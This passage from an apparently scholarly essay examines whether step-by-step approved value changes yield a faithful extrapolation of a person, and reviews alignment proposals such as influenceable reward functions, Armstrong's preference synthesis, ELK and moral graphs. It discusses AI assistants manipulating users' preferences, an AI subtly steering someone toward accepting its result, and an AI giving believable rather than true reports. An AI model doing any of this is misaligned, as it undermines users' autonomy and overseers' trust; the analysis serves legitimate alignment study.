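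Supporters of the parliament use it to answer objections that Sobel raised against ideal advisors in 1994. One was that a person has too many potential advisors, since the idealized version of Clara at thirty may disagree with the idealized version of Clara at sixty. The parliament gives them a way to reach a decision. Sobel also argued that an advisor who had to know what every possible life was like would need to live them one after another, with amnesia in between, and then remember them all at once. Such an advisor might no longer judge the lives fairly, and might even go mad. In the parliament each member can bring the experience of one life, although this means that no member can compare them all. The supporters admit that the parliament may not answer a further objection, that an idealized Clara who is used to a magnificent existence might look at the actual Clara's life as we would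 look at our own after severe brain damage, and advise that she would be better off dead.

Someone still has to choose the members and the voting rule. If most of the paths Clara could take would drive her insane, a parliament drawn at random would have a majority of insane members. Members might also pursue aims of their own, such as making Clara as much like themselves as possible, or prolonging the debate because they will cease to exist when it ends. As we saw, different voting rules can also lead to different careers for Greenie, the environmentalist, even when her ideal selves' rankings stay the same.

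The proposal's supporters can say that they only want a useful guide to what is valuable for Clara, so any reasonable rule will do. This is a good reply if something independent of the parliament settles what is valuable for her, because the rule can then be more or less accurate. But if her extrapolated selves settle it, and they disagree, the rule helps determine the answer it was supposed to find. The members could treat the rule as provisional and vote to amend it, but Yudkowsky's worry about compromise applies here, because members who have to bargain over every change may never agree to stop bargaining. Clara could set a permanent rule before the parliament meets, but this returns the decision to her actual self.

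### Whether to bet on convergence

One can argue that people should defer to reflection even if they doubt that it converges. If the procedures would converge, Clara loses something important by sticking to her present convictions. If they wouldn't, no answer is better than any other, so she loses nothing by deferring.

The argument works well for people who don't yet know what they value, but someone with firm convictions has something to lose. If the procedures don't converge and Clara defers to one anyway, she may give up her special concern for her children for an endpoint she reached by accident. It doesn't help that all the endpoints are on the same footing, because they aren't from her current point of view. Convergence is attractive because it might lead her to values she would stand by after reflecting as well as she can. If she has already reflected that well and stands by her love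 for her children, she already has some of those values.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that deferring would gain Clara 10 units if the procedures converge and lose her 5 if they don't. If p is the chance that they converge, deferring is worth 10p − 5(1 − p) on average, which is positive only if p is greater than 1/3. In the original argument she loses nothing if they don't converge, so any chance of convergence is enough. The surer Clara is of her convictions, the more she has to lose by deferring, and the more likely convergence has to be to make deferring worthwhile.

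She can defer on some questions and not others. She could choose a cautious procedure that she expects to fill in what she is unsure about, such as how much animals matter, without disturbing her love for her children. This seems reasonable, but it can protect Gerald's contempt in the same way. She can give her conviction about her children great weight and still let her other standards count against it, expecting them to lose. If she instead puts it beyond criticism, one standard takes priority over the rest after all. If Hugh had done that with his opinion of the far bank, he would have kept it after the two fines and only expected less of magistrates.

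## Whether approved steps add up to a faithful extrapolation

Suppose the two fines lead Hugh to give up his contempt for the far bank. He has found one of his judgments about other people unreliable, so he starts to examine the rest. He decides that a court shouldn't fine the poor as heavily as the rich, then that it shouldn't imprison anyone, and finally that nobody should judge anyone else. At each stage, he thinks the next change would improve him. But the Hugh who noticed the fines would think the last Hugh had lost his mind, and he wouldn't want an AI to empty the prisons on his behalf.

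According to the own-standards reply, the extrapolated Hugh speaks for the original because the original's standards determined the differences between them. But those standards determined only the first change. Later Hughs chose the others, using standards the original had never held.

### Three charges in one

A critic who says that the last Hugh is "somebody else" could mean any of three things:

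- **The identity charge:** the last Hugh is not the same individual as the first.
- **The foreignness charge:** the last Hugh has concerns that the first, even with an accurate description of them, can't connect with anything he cares about.
- **The authority charge:** the last Hugh's wishes give the first no reason to go along with them.

A subjectivist has little reason to worry about the identity charge. If Hugh falls into a coma, his doctors will ask his wife what he would have wanted, and she may give a better answer than he would if he woke up delirious. So someone can speak for Hugh without being Hugh. Idealizing subjectivism requires only that an idealized person's attitudes determine what is valuable for the original person. One suggestion is that it may be enough for the two to be psychologically continuous, meaning that a chain of overlapping memories, intentions and traits connects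 them, whether or not they are strictly the same individual.

Almost any gradual change preserves continuity, however, including slow indoctrination. It therefore does nothing to answer the other two charges.

An extrapolated self can differ from the original person without being foreign to them. If Anna learns to keep her temper, she will care about her colleagues' feelings in ways she doesn't now, but she can already see why someone would. People can also come to behave very differently without acquiring new concerns. *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad*, a 2026 essay, argues that much of the apparent evil of autocrats comes from things they must do to keep power, such as buying off cronies and crushing rivals. If so, an extrapolated Putin who no longer had to protect his position might be far gentler while caring about much the same things. A commenter replies that many people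 enjoy having power over others for its own sake. To make such a person gentle, an extrapolation would have to change what he cares about, and he might find the result foreign.

### Gandhi and the pills

Scott Alexander's 2012 essay *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* uses a story to show how approved steps can lead to a result the person would have rejected at the start. Someone offers Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that would turn him into an unstoppable murderer. He refuses because he doesn't want people to die. The next offer is a million dollars for a pill that would make him only 1% less reluctant to murder. He accepts, because a man with 99% of Gandhi's reluctance is very unlikely to kill anyone and the money could save lives. After each pill, he gets the same offer.

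The original Gandhi might be content to take five pills and stop at 95%, if he thinks that he could still be sure of keeping to his ideals at that level. But the Gandhi who decides about the sixth pill is already at 95%. He cares a little less about pacifism and wouldn't much mind being at 90%. Alexander supposes that each Gandhi is comfortable with a self up to 5% more murderous than he is, but no more. If we count each 1% as one point out of the original 100, the sequence goes as follows:

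| Steps of five pills | Money received | Reluctance left | Acceptable to the self one step earlier? | Acceptable to the original? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5 million | 95 | yes | yes |
| 2 | $10 million | 90 | yes | no |
| 10 | $50 million | 50 | yes | no |
| 20 | $100 million | 0 | yes | no |

If aᵢ is Gandhi's reluctance after step i, each step is acceptable to the self who takes it as long as aᵢ₋₁ − aᵢ ≤ 5. The original Gandhi accepts the final self only if a₀ − aₙ ≤ 5 too. Ten losses of 5 points each pass the first test but add up to a loss of 50, which fails the second. The same problem arises if each pill instead removes 1% of his remaining reluctance. He never loses all of it, but after 69 pills he has lost half, and the original would reject the self that remains.

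One could object that Gandhi was careless, because approving a change, as defined earlier, means judging an accurate description of the change and its effects. One effect of the first pill is that a slightly less reluctant man will decide about the second. So suppose each successive Gandhi foresees what all the later ones will do, and takes a pill only if he will end up losing 5 points or fewer.

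We can work out where he stops by starting from the bottom. A Gandhi at 5 or below will go down to 0, since he has at most 5 points to lose. A Gandhi at 6 will refuse, because one pill would take him to 5 and he would then go all the way to 0. Gandhis from 7 to 11 can safely go down to 6, knowing that they will stop there, and a Gandhi at 12 will refuse. Gandhis refuse at every multiple of 6, and the highest of these below 100 is 96, so the original Gandhi takes four pills and stops.

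Foresight does stop the drift, but the right number of pills for the real Gandhi then depends, oddly, on what would happen to murderous versions of him that will never exist. If his reluctance could never fall below 1, he would refuse a pill at reluctance levels 1, 7, 13 and so on up to 97, so he would take only three. Foresight also works only because each Gandhi judges everything that would follow, which is much closer to end-to-end approval than to approving one step at a time.

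### When each step seems an improvement

The story has another weakness as an objection to the own-standards reply. Gandhi doesn't think the pills make him a better man, but he puts up with their effects for the money. An AI that extrapolated him by his own standards of improvement would have no reason to give him the pills.

Stuart Armstrong (2013), in *Mahatma Armstrong: CEVed to death*, describes a chain of value changes that happens without any bribes. He starts by wanting to care more about other people. Once he does, he makes himself perfectly altruistic towards humans and somewhat more altruistic towards animals than before. The next Armstrong sees no reason to rank humans above animals, so he cares equally about all sentient creatures. But it isn't clear exactly what sentience is, so he extends his concern to all living things. The line between living and non-living things is also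 unclear, so he decides to value everything worthwhile, including art and beauty, and then everything. The seventh Armstrong notices that animals kill one another and damage valuable rocks, and concludes that he ought to destroy all life and preserve the remaining objects in an unchanging world.

Armstrong says only that something like this could happen to him. He would trust the person he wants to be to do the right things, but adds that "you can't trust them to want to be the right person", especially several levels in. He gives the seventh Armstrong's values no credit for having developed from his own, since torture could also make him accept almost any values. The comparison with torture seems a little unfair, because at each stage he wanted the next change. But later Armstrongs wanted most of the changes, and the question is whether he should trust them.

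Several commenters on the post find mistakes in the chain. One points out that sentience can have vague boundaries without all living things being equally sentient. Another notes that deciding to value everything worthwhile is circular. A better reasoner would presumably have stopped earlier, so the chain may just be a bad extrapolation, but the AI then needs to know what counts as better reasoning. Another comment describes a person showing the chain to a young AI as an example of what to avoid. The AI asks which step was the first forbidden one and what general rule forbids it. The person isn't clever enough to answer and asks the AI to make them cleverer, so the AI asks for a rule about which ways of doing that are safe.

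Removing the fallacies wouldn't solve the problem either. Hugh's steps are all stronger than the step from rocks to the end of all life. Reasonable people could disagree about each of them, and he could still end up with concerns foreign to the magistrate he was.

### A veto for the first self

Armstrong wants his initial values to dominate when they conflict sharply with later ones. End-to-end approval would do this, since the original person must approve the whole path and the person at its end. Alexander's similar remedy for Gandhi is a Schelling fence, an arbitrary boundary made effective by a commitment not to cross it. Gandhi could swear to take only five pills, or give his most valuable possessions to a friend with instructions to destroy them if he takes a sixth. The Gandhi at 95% would prefer to put the fence at 90%, so the commitment has to be strong enough to stop him from moving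 it.

An AI could enforce a fence more easily, because the later Gandhis exist only in its model and it can stop extrapolating. It also has a good reason to obey the original Gandhi over the later ones, since he is the one it is supposed to represent.

But end-to-end approval protects bad starting points just as well. Suppose a hired killer with no reluctance to murder is offered a million dollars for each pill he takes, and each pill makes him 1 point more reluctant. He would accept a reluctance of 5 but would despise himself as a coward at 50. If each self can accept a change of 5 points, stepwise approval could gradually turn him into a pacifist, while end-to-end approval would stop him at 5.

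Ordinary moral learning faces the same obstacle. One of Armstrong's commenters imagines children who realize they will grow up to care more about work and less about play, and set out to solve this "problem of growing up". Another imagines an eighteenth-century man who opposes rights for black people because he correctly foresees that the same arguments would later lead to rights for women. Arbital includes a question for people with liberal democratic values: if they would predictably want to adjust their definition of those values after more discussion, would they really want an AI to hold them to the present one?

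Kaj Sotala, in *You cannot be mistaken about (not) wanting to wirehead*, asks what makes one way of altering a mind more acceptable than another, and warns that the obvious answer, our present consent, is "filled with pitfalls". One way to improve on bare consent, proposed by a commenter on Armstrong's post, is for the AI to simulate an argument between the first self and the last, and accept the last self's values only if the first self is convinced. The original Gandhi would presumably remain a pacifist after hearing the murderer's case, while the eighteenth-century man might be persuaded.

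Another commenter asks whether being convinced by hypnosis or clever manipulation would count. The proposer would forbid anything the listener would consider unfair manipulation if they knew all the facts, and someone else suggests allowing only written if-then statements with probabilities attached. These restrictions might help, but a successful argument changes the person who hears it. If the eighteenth-century man debates his last self for ten years and accepts one point after another, the person who finally approves is no longer the original. The veto has gradually passed to the later selves it was supposed to restrain. A shorter debate would leave the veto with the original, but he would learn less from it.

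A veto also doesn't settle what the AI should do next. When Armstrong imagines learning where his path leads, he resolves to change it, but he isn't sure how. He might give up wanting to be more altruistic, or leave his motives alone, or avoid learning more. Each of these desires seemed good to him, and "something's going to have to give". His rejection of the last Armstrong is compatible with giving up his wish for more altruism, in which case the AI should leave him as he is. It is also compatible with giving up only his dislike of vague boundaries, in which case the AI could still take him as far as caring about all sentient creatures.

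### More vetoes and a limit on change

We could also require every self on the path to approve all the later ones. A path of ten steps would then need 55 approvals instead of ten. This adds nothing in Gandhi's case, because the original is already the hardest to satisfy, but it matters when a path doubles back. Suppose Anna's extrapolation takes her through two years of fierce religious devotion, which she then outgrows. The original Anna might be happy with the woman she becomes, but the devout Anna would condemn her as an apostate and block the result, even though the devout Anna never existed and neither the original nor the final Anna agrees with her.

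The extra vetoes are more attractive if the passing phase was a period of unusual insight, because they would stop Anna from losing what she had learned. But we would need some other standard to distinguish insight from zealotry.

A commenter on Armstrong's post suggests a milder way to use many selves, in which the AI acts only on what a person would want under almost any reasonable extrapolation. He thinks an end to involuntary human death would almost certainly qualify in his case, but he is less sure about the interests of animals. This rule would keep the seventh Armstrong from destroying all life, since few other versions of him would agree. It would also leave out anything that only a few of the possible selves had learned.

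Another proposal limits the number of steps between a person and their extrapolated self to two or three, and lets the extrapolated self change the limit later. Three of Gandhi's five-pill steps would leave him at 85. If he can then raise the limit, he probably will, and the drift starts again. Even a fixed limit has a problem, because steps have no natural size, and an AI could count a year of reading as one change or as fifty.

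Limiting the total amount of change would be better, but this requires a way to measure it. Suppose a man's pacifism falls by 20 points while his taste in music shifts by 80. If points count equally, the change in musical taste is four times as large. If a point of pacifism counts ten times as much as a point of musical taste, the loss of pacifism is the larger change, at 200 to 80. The obvious way to set these weights is by how much the original man would mind each change, but limiting change on that basis is very close to giving him a veto. If we ignore what he minds, the measure won't distinguish between becoming much kinder and becoming much crueler.

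### Distance, spread and muddle

Yudkowsky would reduce an extrapolated self's influence for muddle and spread as well as for distance, though he calls all three measures ad hoc. Muddle is self-contradiction, and spread is unpredictability. For example, someone's volition about a banana has spread if the AI can predict only a 30% chance that they will want it tomorrow.

Spread, muddle and distance all fail to detect what happened to Gandhi. His path has almost no spread, since anyone who knows the rule can predict it. It has no muddle, because each Gandhi knows what he wants. Distance is greatest for volitions the person can't understand, but the original Gandhi would understand the murderer he becomes and be outraged.

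An AI that wanted to avoid replacing people would therefore also need to measure how strongly the original person would oppose a volition that they understood. When one human claims to be helping another, Yudkowsky treats opposition as decisive if the person being helped has heard the argument and still disagrees. He writes that nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition over Fred's protests. But he doesn't apply the same limit to a genie. He sees little moral difference between a genie shooting Fred and a genie granting Fred's dangerous wish because Fred told it to stop talking back when it tried to explain the danger.

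His rule that distant selves can warn more easily than they can command also takes account of how specific the outcome is. He requires less agreement for preventing one specific outcome than for steering people towards one, because prevention leaves almost every other future open. The narrower the outcome, the easier it should be for distant selves to prevent and the harder it should be for them to bring about.

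### A self the size of a galaxy

The rule matters most for people who have changed beyond recognition. When the Clara with a brain the size of a galaxy was only an adviser, the actual Clara could decide how far to trust her. But an AI might instead reach that self by extrapolating the actual Clara, with each self along the way approving the next step.

The enormous Clara's ideal world consists of light bouncing between microscopic mirrors in very complicated patterns, which compute something the actual Clara has no concept of. The enormous Clara can only describe it as a bit like happiness, or perhaps like abstract jazz, and probably not conscious. The actual Clara would rather have a world full of happy puppies, but the enormous Clara tells her that this would be a terrible mistake.

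Under Yudkowsky's rule, the request for mirrors should have very little force, because it is very specific and comes from a great distance, while the warning about puppies should have more. If the warning applies only to puppies, Clara can give it some weight and consider otters. But if it applies to everything except the mirrors, it leaves her one option and is really a command. Her enormous self could also get its way by objecting to the puppies, then to the otters, and then to whatever she suggests next. Each warning would exclude very little, just as each of Gandhi's pills removed little of his pacifism, so the AI would have to consider what all the warnings excluded together.

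Clara can also judge parts of a world she doesn't understand. Yudkowsky points out that Fred, as a hunter-gatherer, may not know what a paperclip or a solar system is, but he still wouldn't want an AI to fill the solar system with paperclips. Similarly, Clara can't assess what the mirrors compute, but she may object to a universe in which nobody is conscious. Her objection could be mistaken. The enormous Clara may have discovered something wonderful or drifted as far from her as the last Gandhi did from the first, and Clara can't tell which.

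A similar case in the debate about idealizing subjectivism involves a dog. Someone deciding whether to put down a sick dog could imagine enlarging its mind until it knew everything, then asking what it wanted. Few people would think the answer settled what was best for the dog. If a Clara with an enormously enlarged mind has more authority over Clara than the enlarged dog has over the dog, the two cases must differ in some relevant way.

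On the own-standards reply, Clara differs from the dog because she has views about which changes would improve her, so she can at least approve the first few steps. The dog has no such views, and whoever enlarged its mind would have to choose all the changes. But Clara developed her standards while thinking about simplicity and her children, and they may not cover whether she should acquire a brain the size of a galaxy. If they don't, she neither approves nor rejects that change, and on this question she is in much the same position as the dog.

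### What each kind of approval can answer

If continuity is enough for identity, the identity charge can be answered without any approval. Answering the foreignness charge does take approval, but stepwise approval isn't enough, since each Gandhi accepts the next and the last is still foreign to the first. End-to-end approval can answer it when the original understands the person at the end and can see the point of what that person cares about. The Gandhi at 95 passes this test. But the test also rules out learning anything whose value people can't appreciate beforehand, or after an argument short enough to leave them much as they were.

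The authority charge is different, because people can give authority to someone whose concerns they don't share or understand. Clara might tell the AI to follow whichever self she would reach through a series of approved steps. If she knew about Gandhi and the seven Armstrongs when she said this, the last self would have a claim to speak for her that the last Gandhi lacks. That claim would come from her approval of the procedure, and the later selves' approval of each step would matter only because she had decided it should.

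Clara might still change her mind if she saw the result, as Armstrong does. She approved the procedure without knowing where it led, so she could reasonably say that she had now learned something important about it. But she might also have expected to recoil and asked the AI to ignore her reaction. An eighteenth-century man who suspected that some of his horror was prejudice could have good reason to make that request. It would be a safeguard in the other direction, stopping the earlier self from interfering with the later ones. The request would give Clara the chance to learn things she can't yet appreciate, but it would also risk giving power to someone she would now consider a monster, and an AI that held her to it would be overruling the only Clara who exists.

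Hugh doesn't have to make the same choice about everything. He could let the AI follow his later selves on the size of fines, where a mistake would be fairly easy to correct, and tell it to ask him before it opens the prisons.

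## Alignment proposals that rely on people's own judgments of improvement

The later Hughs who might empty the prisons exist only in an AI's model of Hugh. An AI that works for the real Hugh will also talk to him, and may change what he thinks by doing so. If he asks it to follow his later opinions about fines, it could comply by finding out what he comes to believe or by getting him to believe something convenient. Anyone who wants to build an AI around people's own judgments of improvement has to decide whose judgments to use, and when, given that the AI can influence them.

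### Preferences that an AI can change

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) uses an example to show what can go wrong when developers assume that people's preferences stay the same. Alice has health problems, so she asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Some time afterwards she tells it to forget all that and order fast food. Suppose the developers trained the assistant to maximize Alice's future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well. It therefore soothes her, and she ends up eating badly without guilt and truly content. By then she endorses the assistant's influence, though her earlier self might be horrified by it.

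In the usual mathematical model of an AI's choices, each action changes the state of the world, and one fixed reward function scores every step. Carroll and colleagues add the person's cognitive state, θ, which covers their preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how they rate things. An action can change θ as well as the world, and each θ has its own reward function, R_θ. They call a situation normatively ambiguous if no single plan is best by every reward function the person could come to have.

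Their simplest example is Bob, whose AI can either show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows them, he becomes a conspiracy theorist, and if it then does nothing, he returns to normal. The normal Bob never wants to see the theories and the conspiracy theorist always does, and each wants his preference followed even if he turns into the other. This makes it ambiguous what Bob wants, so the AI needs a rule for choosing which Bob's preferences to follow.

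One rule scores each step by the preferences Bob has at that step. Normal Bob rates the first conspiracy theory at −100, but it converts him, and he rates every later one at 100. Over H steps, the total is −100 + 100(H − 1) = 100(H − 2). If doing nothing scores 0, converting him scores higher whenever H is greater than 2. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning already follow something close to this rule, because they count clicks, which reflect what the user wants at the time.

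Another rule scores every step by Bob's initial preferences. If he starts out normal, the AI leaves him alone. But if he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the AI keeps feeding him conspiracy theories forever, even though he would recover if it stopped. Developers may produce this result when they learn a person's preferences once and then train an AI on them. A therapy chatbot trained this way might encourage a user's unhealthy patterns of thought just because he endorsed them at the start, even if he would later question them.

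The initial rule doesn't remove the AI's incentive to influence people either. In a case adapted from Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI could motivate him to, and he would then hate the life. His initial preferences imply that the AI should push him into it. His case is the reverse of Alice's, since he approves of the change beforehand and regrets it afterwards.

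Carroll and colleagues propose a rule that lets the AI influence people only when the influence is unambiguously desirable. Bob's two selves disagree about conspiracy theories, so the rule gives the AI no reason to show him any. That seems right, but for almost anything that changes someone's mind, some person they could have become would object to it. After comparing eight rules, Carroll and colleagues conclude that each either tends to cause undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. In many settings, inaction is the only optimal behaviour under the cautious rules.

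They also point out that a different story with the same mathematics can make the influence seem desirable. Suppose Bob's AI nags him to go running. He hates the first run, loves all the later ones, and goes back to hating them if the nagging stops. The numbers could be the same as before, but many people would now want the AI to nag him. Similarly, the same model of Clara's reflections could describe either thinking or indoctrination.

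Bob's standards of improvement might distinguish the two stories, since he may want to be fit and not want to be gullible. The model doesn't represent those standards separately. His reward function rates actions and their effects on the world, so his view of becoming a conspiracy theorist shows up only in how he rates the action that would make him one. We could let him rate changes to his own mind as well, but Carroll and colleagues note that this wouldn't settle which version of Bob should do the rating. They doubt that any definitive rule exists. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of changing selves.

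### Judging everything at one moment

Stuart Armstrong imagined his own altruism gradually leading him to destroy all life. His 2019 research agenda avoids some of this trouble by working from a person's preferences at or around a single moment. *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), a Future of Life Institute podcast page, introduces the agenda and explains that the AI would do most of the work of inferring what people prefer. People would supply the assumptions, the definitions and the method of combining the results.

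The AI starts from what Armstrong calls partial preferences, which are comparisons people make in their heads between situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich rather than poor. It infers them from how the person would answer hypothetical questions too short to give them new ideas. It generalizes the preferences, gives each a weight, and adds them up into a utility function, which assigns a number to every way the world could go. According to *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong’s “Research Agenda v0.9”*, the preferences come in levels, with preferences about other preferences above the ones they concern. The AI combines them from the top down and updates its procedure after each level.

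Suppose Harriet, who wants her co-worker to suffer and wishes she didn't, has malice with a weight of 6 and sympathy for him with a weight of 3. Her wish to be rid of the malice belongs to a higher level, and it adjusts the weights below. If it cuts the malice by three quarters, to 1.5, her sympathy outweighs the malice. If it is only a faint wish and cuts the malice by a quarter, to 4.5, the malice still outweighs her sympathy. Armstrong intends this, since he thinks a vague preference about one's preferences need not overrule a strong feeling such as love for a particular person. On his plan, Harriet's standards influence her other wishes but don't automatically outrank them, even on the question of how she should change.

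People may also have preferences about how the AI combines preferences. Clara, for example, might want simple ones to count for more. Armstrong would have the AI first combine all such preferences by a standard method, then use the result to adjust how it combines the rest. The regress stops at the standard method, which the designers choose and which serves much the same purpose as Yudkowsky's initial dynamic. If Clara dislikes that method, the AI still uses it to decide how much her dislike counts, just as club members who want to repeal a two-thirds rule need two thirds of the votes to do it.

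Armstrong has a good reason for not letting such preferences apply to themselves. If they did, "I want a simple moral system" would increase its own weight because it is a simple preference, while "I want complexity in my values" would reduce its own weight because it is also simple. He therefore lets each preference govern only those below it, and admits he has no full solution for preferences that refer to themselves.

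One of these is very common. If a machine announced what someone really preferred, that person would probably object simply because a machine had announced it. Armstrong suggests that people might be more willing to accept the result if they helped to construct it. He adds that, if the result is fairly safe, we might want the AI to subtly manipulate the person towards accepting it. A commenter replied that anyone who discovered the manipulation would have more reason to rebel. Manipulation would also make the person's acceptance worthless as a defence against the replacement charge, like the egoist Maria's approval of the novel.

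The agenda can correct factual mistakes. If a woman wants to date a man because she thinks he will make her happy and respected, the AI records that she wants happiness and respect, and steers her away from him if she is wrong about him. It could correct Walter's plan to rename the square in the same way. But Armstrong accepts that if a person is bigoted, the function the AI constructs for them will include that bigotry, so it would preserve Gerald's contempt.

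It is less clear how the method would treat Maria's wish to be guided by the woman she would be after a year in a hospital. Armstrong is wary of preferences such as "if I hear a convincing argument for something, I want to prefer it", because a clever enough speaker could use them to instil almost any preference. He would count them only if a short stream of information that is unlikely to manipulate the person could meet their conditions, and a year in a hospital is not short. The restriction protects Maria from drifting step by step into values she would reject, but it also discounts her wish to learn, which is one of her strongest. Armstrong thinks moral growth is hard to accommodate and that the method may need to make explicit room for it.

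### Delegating to tomorrow's self

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, allows for much more growth. Most of the report is about how to get an AI to reveal what it knows. In its example, an AI guards a diamond by choosing actions that it predicts will look good on camera. A plan that keeps the diamond safe could produce the same footage as one that covers up its theft. To predict the footage correctly, the AI must in some sense know whether the diamond is safe, and the problem is to train it to answer honestly when asked.

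Training the AI on questions whose answers people can check may not be enough, because it might learn to give the answer people would believe after watching the footage instead of the true answer. Both policies score the same on every training question, and their answers differ only when people are fooled.

An appendix supposes that someone has solved this problem and uses the honest answers to give an AI a goal. If Clara were the person in charge, the procedure would run as follows:

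1. The AI considers many courses of action and predicts the future that each would lead to. These futures contain people to whom Clara could hand over her decisions, most of them versions of herself a day older.
2. Clara asks the AI what would happen to these people over the next 24 hours, and picks the one she would most like to delegate to. If one has eaten and another has missed a meal, she will probably pick the first. She doesn't have to judge the long-term consequences.
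3. The AI predicts whom that person, H₁, would choose from the same range of possible futures. The choice is H₂.
4. It repeats this many times, through H₃, H₄ and so on, until it reaches a final delegate. It then chooses its action by predicting how much the final delegate would like it.

Clara can also delegate to someone other than her future self, such as a person she thinks is wiser, or to a machine. Because the future is uncertain, a realistic version would have her choose among probability distributions over people. Christiano and colleagues present this as a sketch, meant to show that honest answers to fairly simple questions might be enough to guide a powerful AI.

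Christiano and colleagues don't expect the AI to predict in detail the opinions of someone at the end of a very long chain. Whatever Clara's distant successors come to value, they will be unhappy if they have lost all control over their future, so the AI can keep people safe, acquire resources for them, leave their options open, and wait for them to work out what they want. The delegates are people who could live in the futures the AI considers, growing older in the ordinary way under its protection. In the online thread *how is arc planning to use elk*, someone working on the project adds that this kind of alignment isn't a substitute for people deciding how they want to reflect and develop.

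In the terms used earlier, this is stepwise approval. The regress stops with today's Clara, who picks H₁ by her present standards, without advice from an improved Clara. She judges only what happens in a single day, and if her standards are reliable about anything, they are probably reliable about that. Christiano and colleagues concede that small errors at each step could make the whole process go badly wrong. They reply that ordinary life carries the same risk, since people always make choices that affect who they will be tomorrow.

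This is a fair reply if the AI leaves the risks of ordinary life roughly unchanged. It is less reassuring if something is carefully choosing what influences Clara. Suppose a brilliant marketer who wants the world to make more paperclips selects a ten-second advertisement for her to watch, and five years later she decides that paperclips are wonderful. No day in those five years looked wrong to her, and an honest AI might have nothing to report that she could recognize as manipulation.

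Christiano and colleagues answer that manipulation of this kind is rare by default, because it happens only when somebody selects it. Clara might have been equally willing to watch any of a thousand advertisements. If 999 of them would each leave her thinking that a world of paperclips would be dreadful, the AI can discount the one version of her who disagrees, even without knowing how that advertisement worked.

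They notice a difficulty with relying on the average. People might stay sane only when they breathe a particular mixture of gases, and slowly go mad in most others. If the AI considered many possible atmospheres, most of the conclusions would come from people who had gone mad. They would therefore let other arguments override the average, such as an argument that one situation is most like those humans are adapted to.

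Averaging can also suppress learning. Suppose Gerald would be equally happy to read any of a thousand books this winter, and one of them would lead him to question his contempt for the far bank. That effect is as rare as the advertisement's, and beforehand he would dislike the result just as much. Reading that book is also no closer to the conditions in which humans evolved than reading the others. An AI that discounted the Clara who loves paperclips would apparently have to discount the Gerald who sympathizes with the far bank too. We could say that Gerald has learned something and Clara hasn't, but we would be using a standard that Gerald doesn't have.

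The whole procedure also depends on the AI answering honestly. In 2021 Christiano and colleagues hoped to make significant progress by the end of 2022, either towards a way of getting honest answers or towards understanding why the problem was hard. Ward, Rapoport and colleagues (2026) now state the problem formally, using causal influence diagrams to describe the relationship between an AI and its training environment. This should make it clearer what would count as success, but Clara needs a method that works. Without one, she might choose tomorrow's self because of a flattering but inaccurate report, and so approve a different change from the one that actually took place.

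### Asking which value is wiser

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, collected judgments of improvement from 500 Americans, representative of the country by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three questions that someone might ask a chatbot. One came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, one from a parent whose ten-year-old refused to do his homework, and one from somebody asking what weapons the January 6 rioters had used.

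A chatbot built on GPT-4 then interviewed the participants about how an AI should reply. If someone offered a slogan, such as "abortion is murder", it asked what they had paid attention to in their own choices. It summarized each participant's answers on a card. One card might be about helping the girl find people with more life experience, and another about helping her make her own choice. Klingefjord and colleagues report that 97% of participants ended up with a card.

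Klingefjord and colleagues compared the values by how wise people considered them. By their definition, a person considers one value wiser than another in some context if, having learned to choose by the first, they no longer need the second. The first value might have clarified what mattered about the second, or balanced it against other concerns. GPT-4 wrote stories about characters who moved from one value to another in this way. Each participant read three stories and said whether the character had become wiser, or answered "not sure". When a majority agreed that the character had become wiser, the move became a link in what the researchers call a moral graph. The finished graph had 85 values and 100 links.

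The leading values were chosen with PageRank, an algorithm that passes support along chains of links. If people judge value B wiser than value A, and value C wiser than B, then C benefits from both judgments. "Informed Autonomy", the value mentioned most often by participants who had considered an abortion, rose in this ranking as more people took part, but slipped slightly when only direct votes were counted. This is some evidence that the process can find relevant experience without anyone naming the experts in advance, though it comes from one value on one topic.

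Klingefjord and colleagues report that 89.1% of participants felt well represented by the process. When shown their own value next to one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise, 89% thought theirs had been placed fairly. Three quarters said they had gained respect for the other participants. The process also scored higher on questions about legitimacy than a method in which people submit and vote on statements for an AI to follow.

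Klingefjord and colleagues stop the regress at ordinary people's present reactions to a short story. They don't look for an ultimate principle behind these reactions, because they think each move from one value to another can be justified locally, as an improvement on the earlier value. They contrast this with coherent extrapolated volition, which in their view treats people as black boxes whose wishes an AI must simulate, whereas people can inspect a moral graph and trace a value back to the participants who supplied it.

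But the stories may have influenced the verdicts. GPT-4 wrote them to make each move seem like a plausible gain in wisdom, and Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story could sway people. One could test this by having GPT-4 write an equally persuasive story about the opposite move and seeing how many participants approved of that too. Each link in the final graph also received few verdicts. If all 500 participants judged three stories each, they made 1,500 judgments, or at most 15 per link on average.

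Participants judged single moves, but the ranking depends on chains of them. Suppose Ann and Ben approve of the move from B to A, and Ben and Cath approve of the move from A to D. Each move has two votes out of three, but only Ben has approved both, so a majority might well reject a direct move from B to D. Klingefjord and colleagues found only one small cycle in their graph, whose links they ignored, and some evidence that support carries over a single extra step. They say that longer chains need more research. That need would be more pressing if, as they hope, a superintelligent AI could add new links for people to check, since a long chain of approved links could lead people astray, as the pills did Gandhi.

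Feeling represented also does not show that someone's standards are sound. If researchers ran the study in Gerald's town, participants might judge that a man grows wiser when he moves from fairness towards everyone to loyalty towards his own people, and nearly all of them could feel well represented.

The study also doesn't answer the replacement charge for individuals. The people who became wiser were characters in stories, and most of the people who judged them didn't know the person who had supplied the original value. A woman who thinks her value was placed fairly hasn't agreed to become someone who lives by the value above it, just as people who accept that an election was fair often still prefer the candidate who lost.

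### Different places to stop

All these proposals stop the regress by letting some judgment count without further approval, but they choose different judgments:

| Proposal | Whose standards | When | What stops the regress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial-preference rule | the person's | at the start | the AI ignores all later changes |
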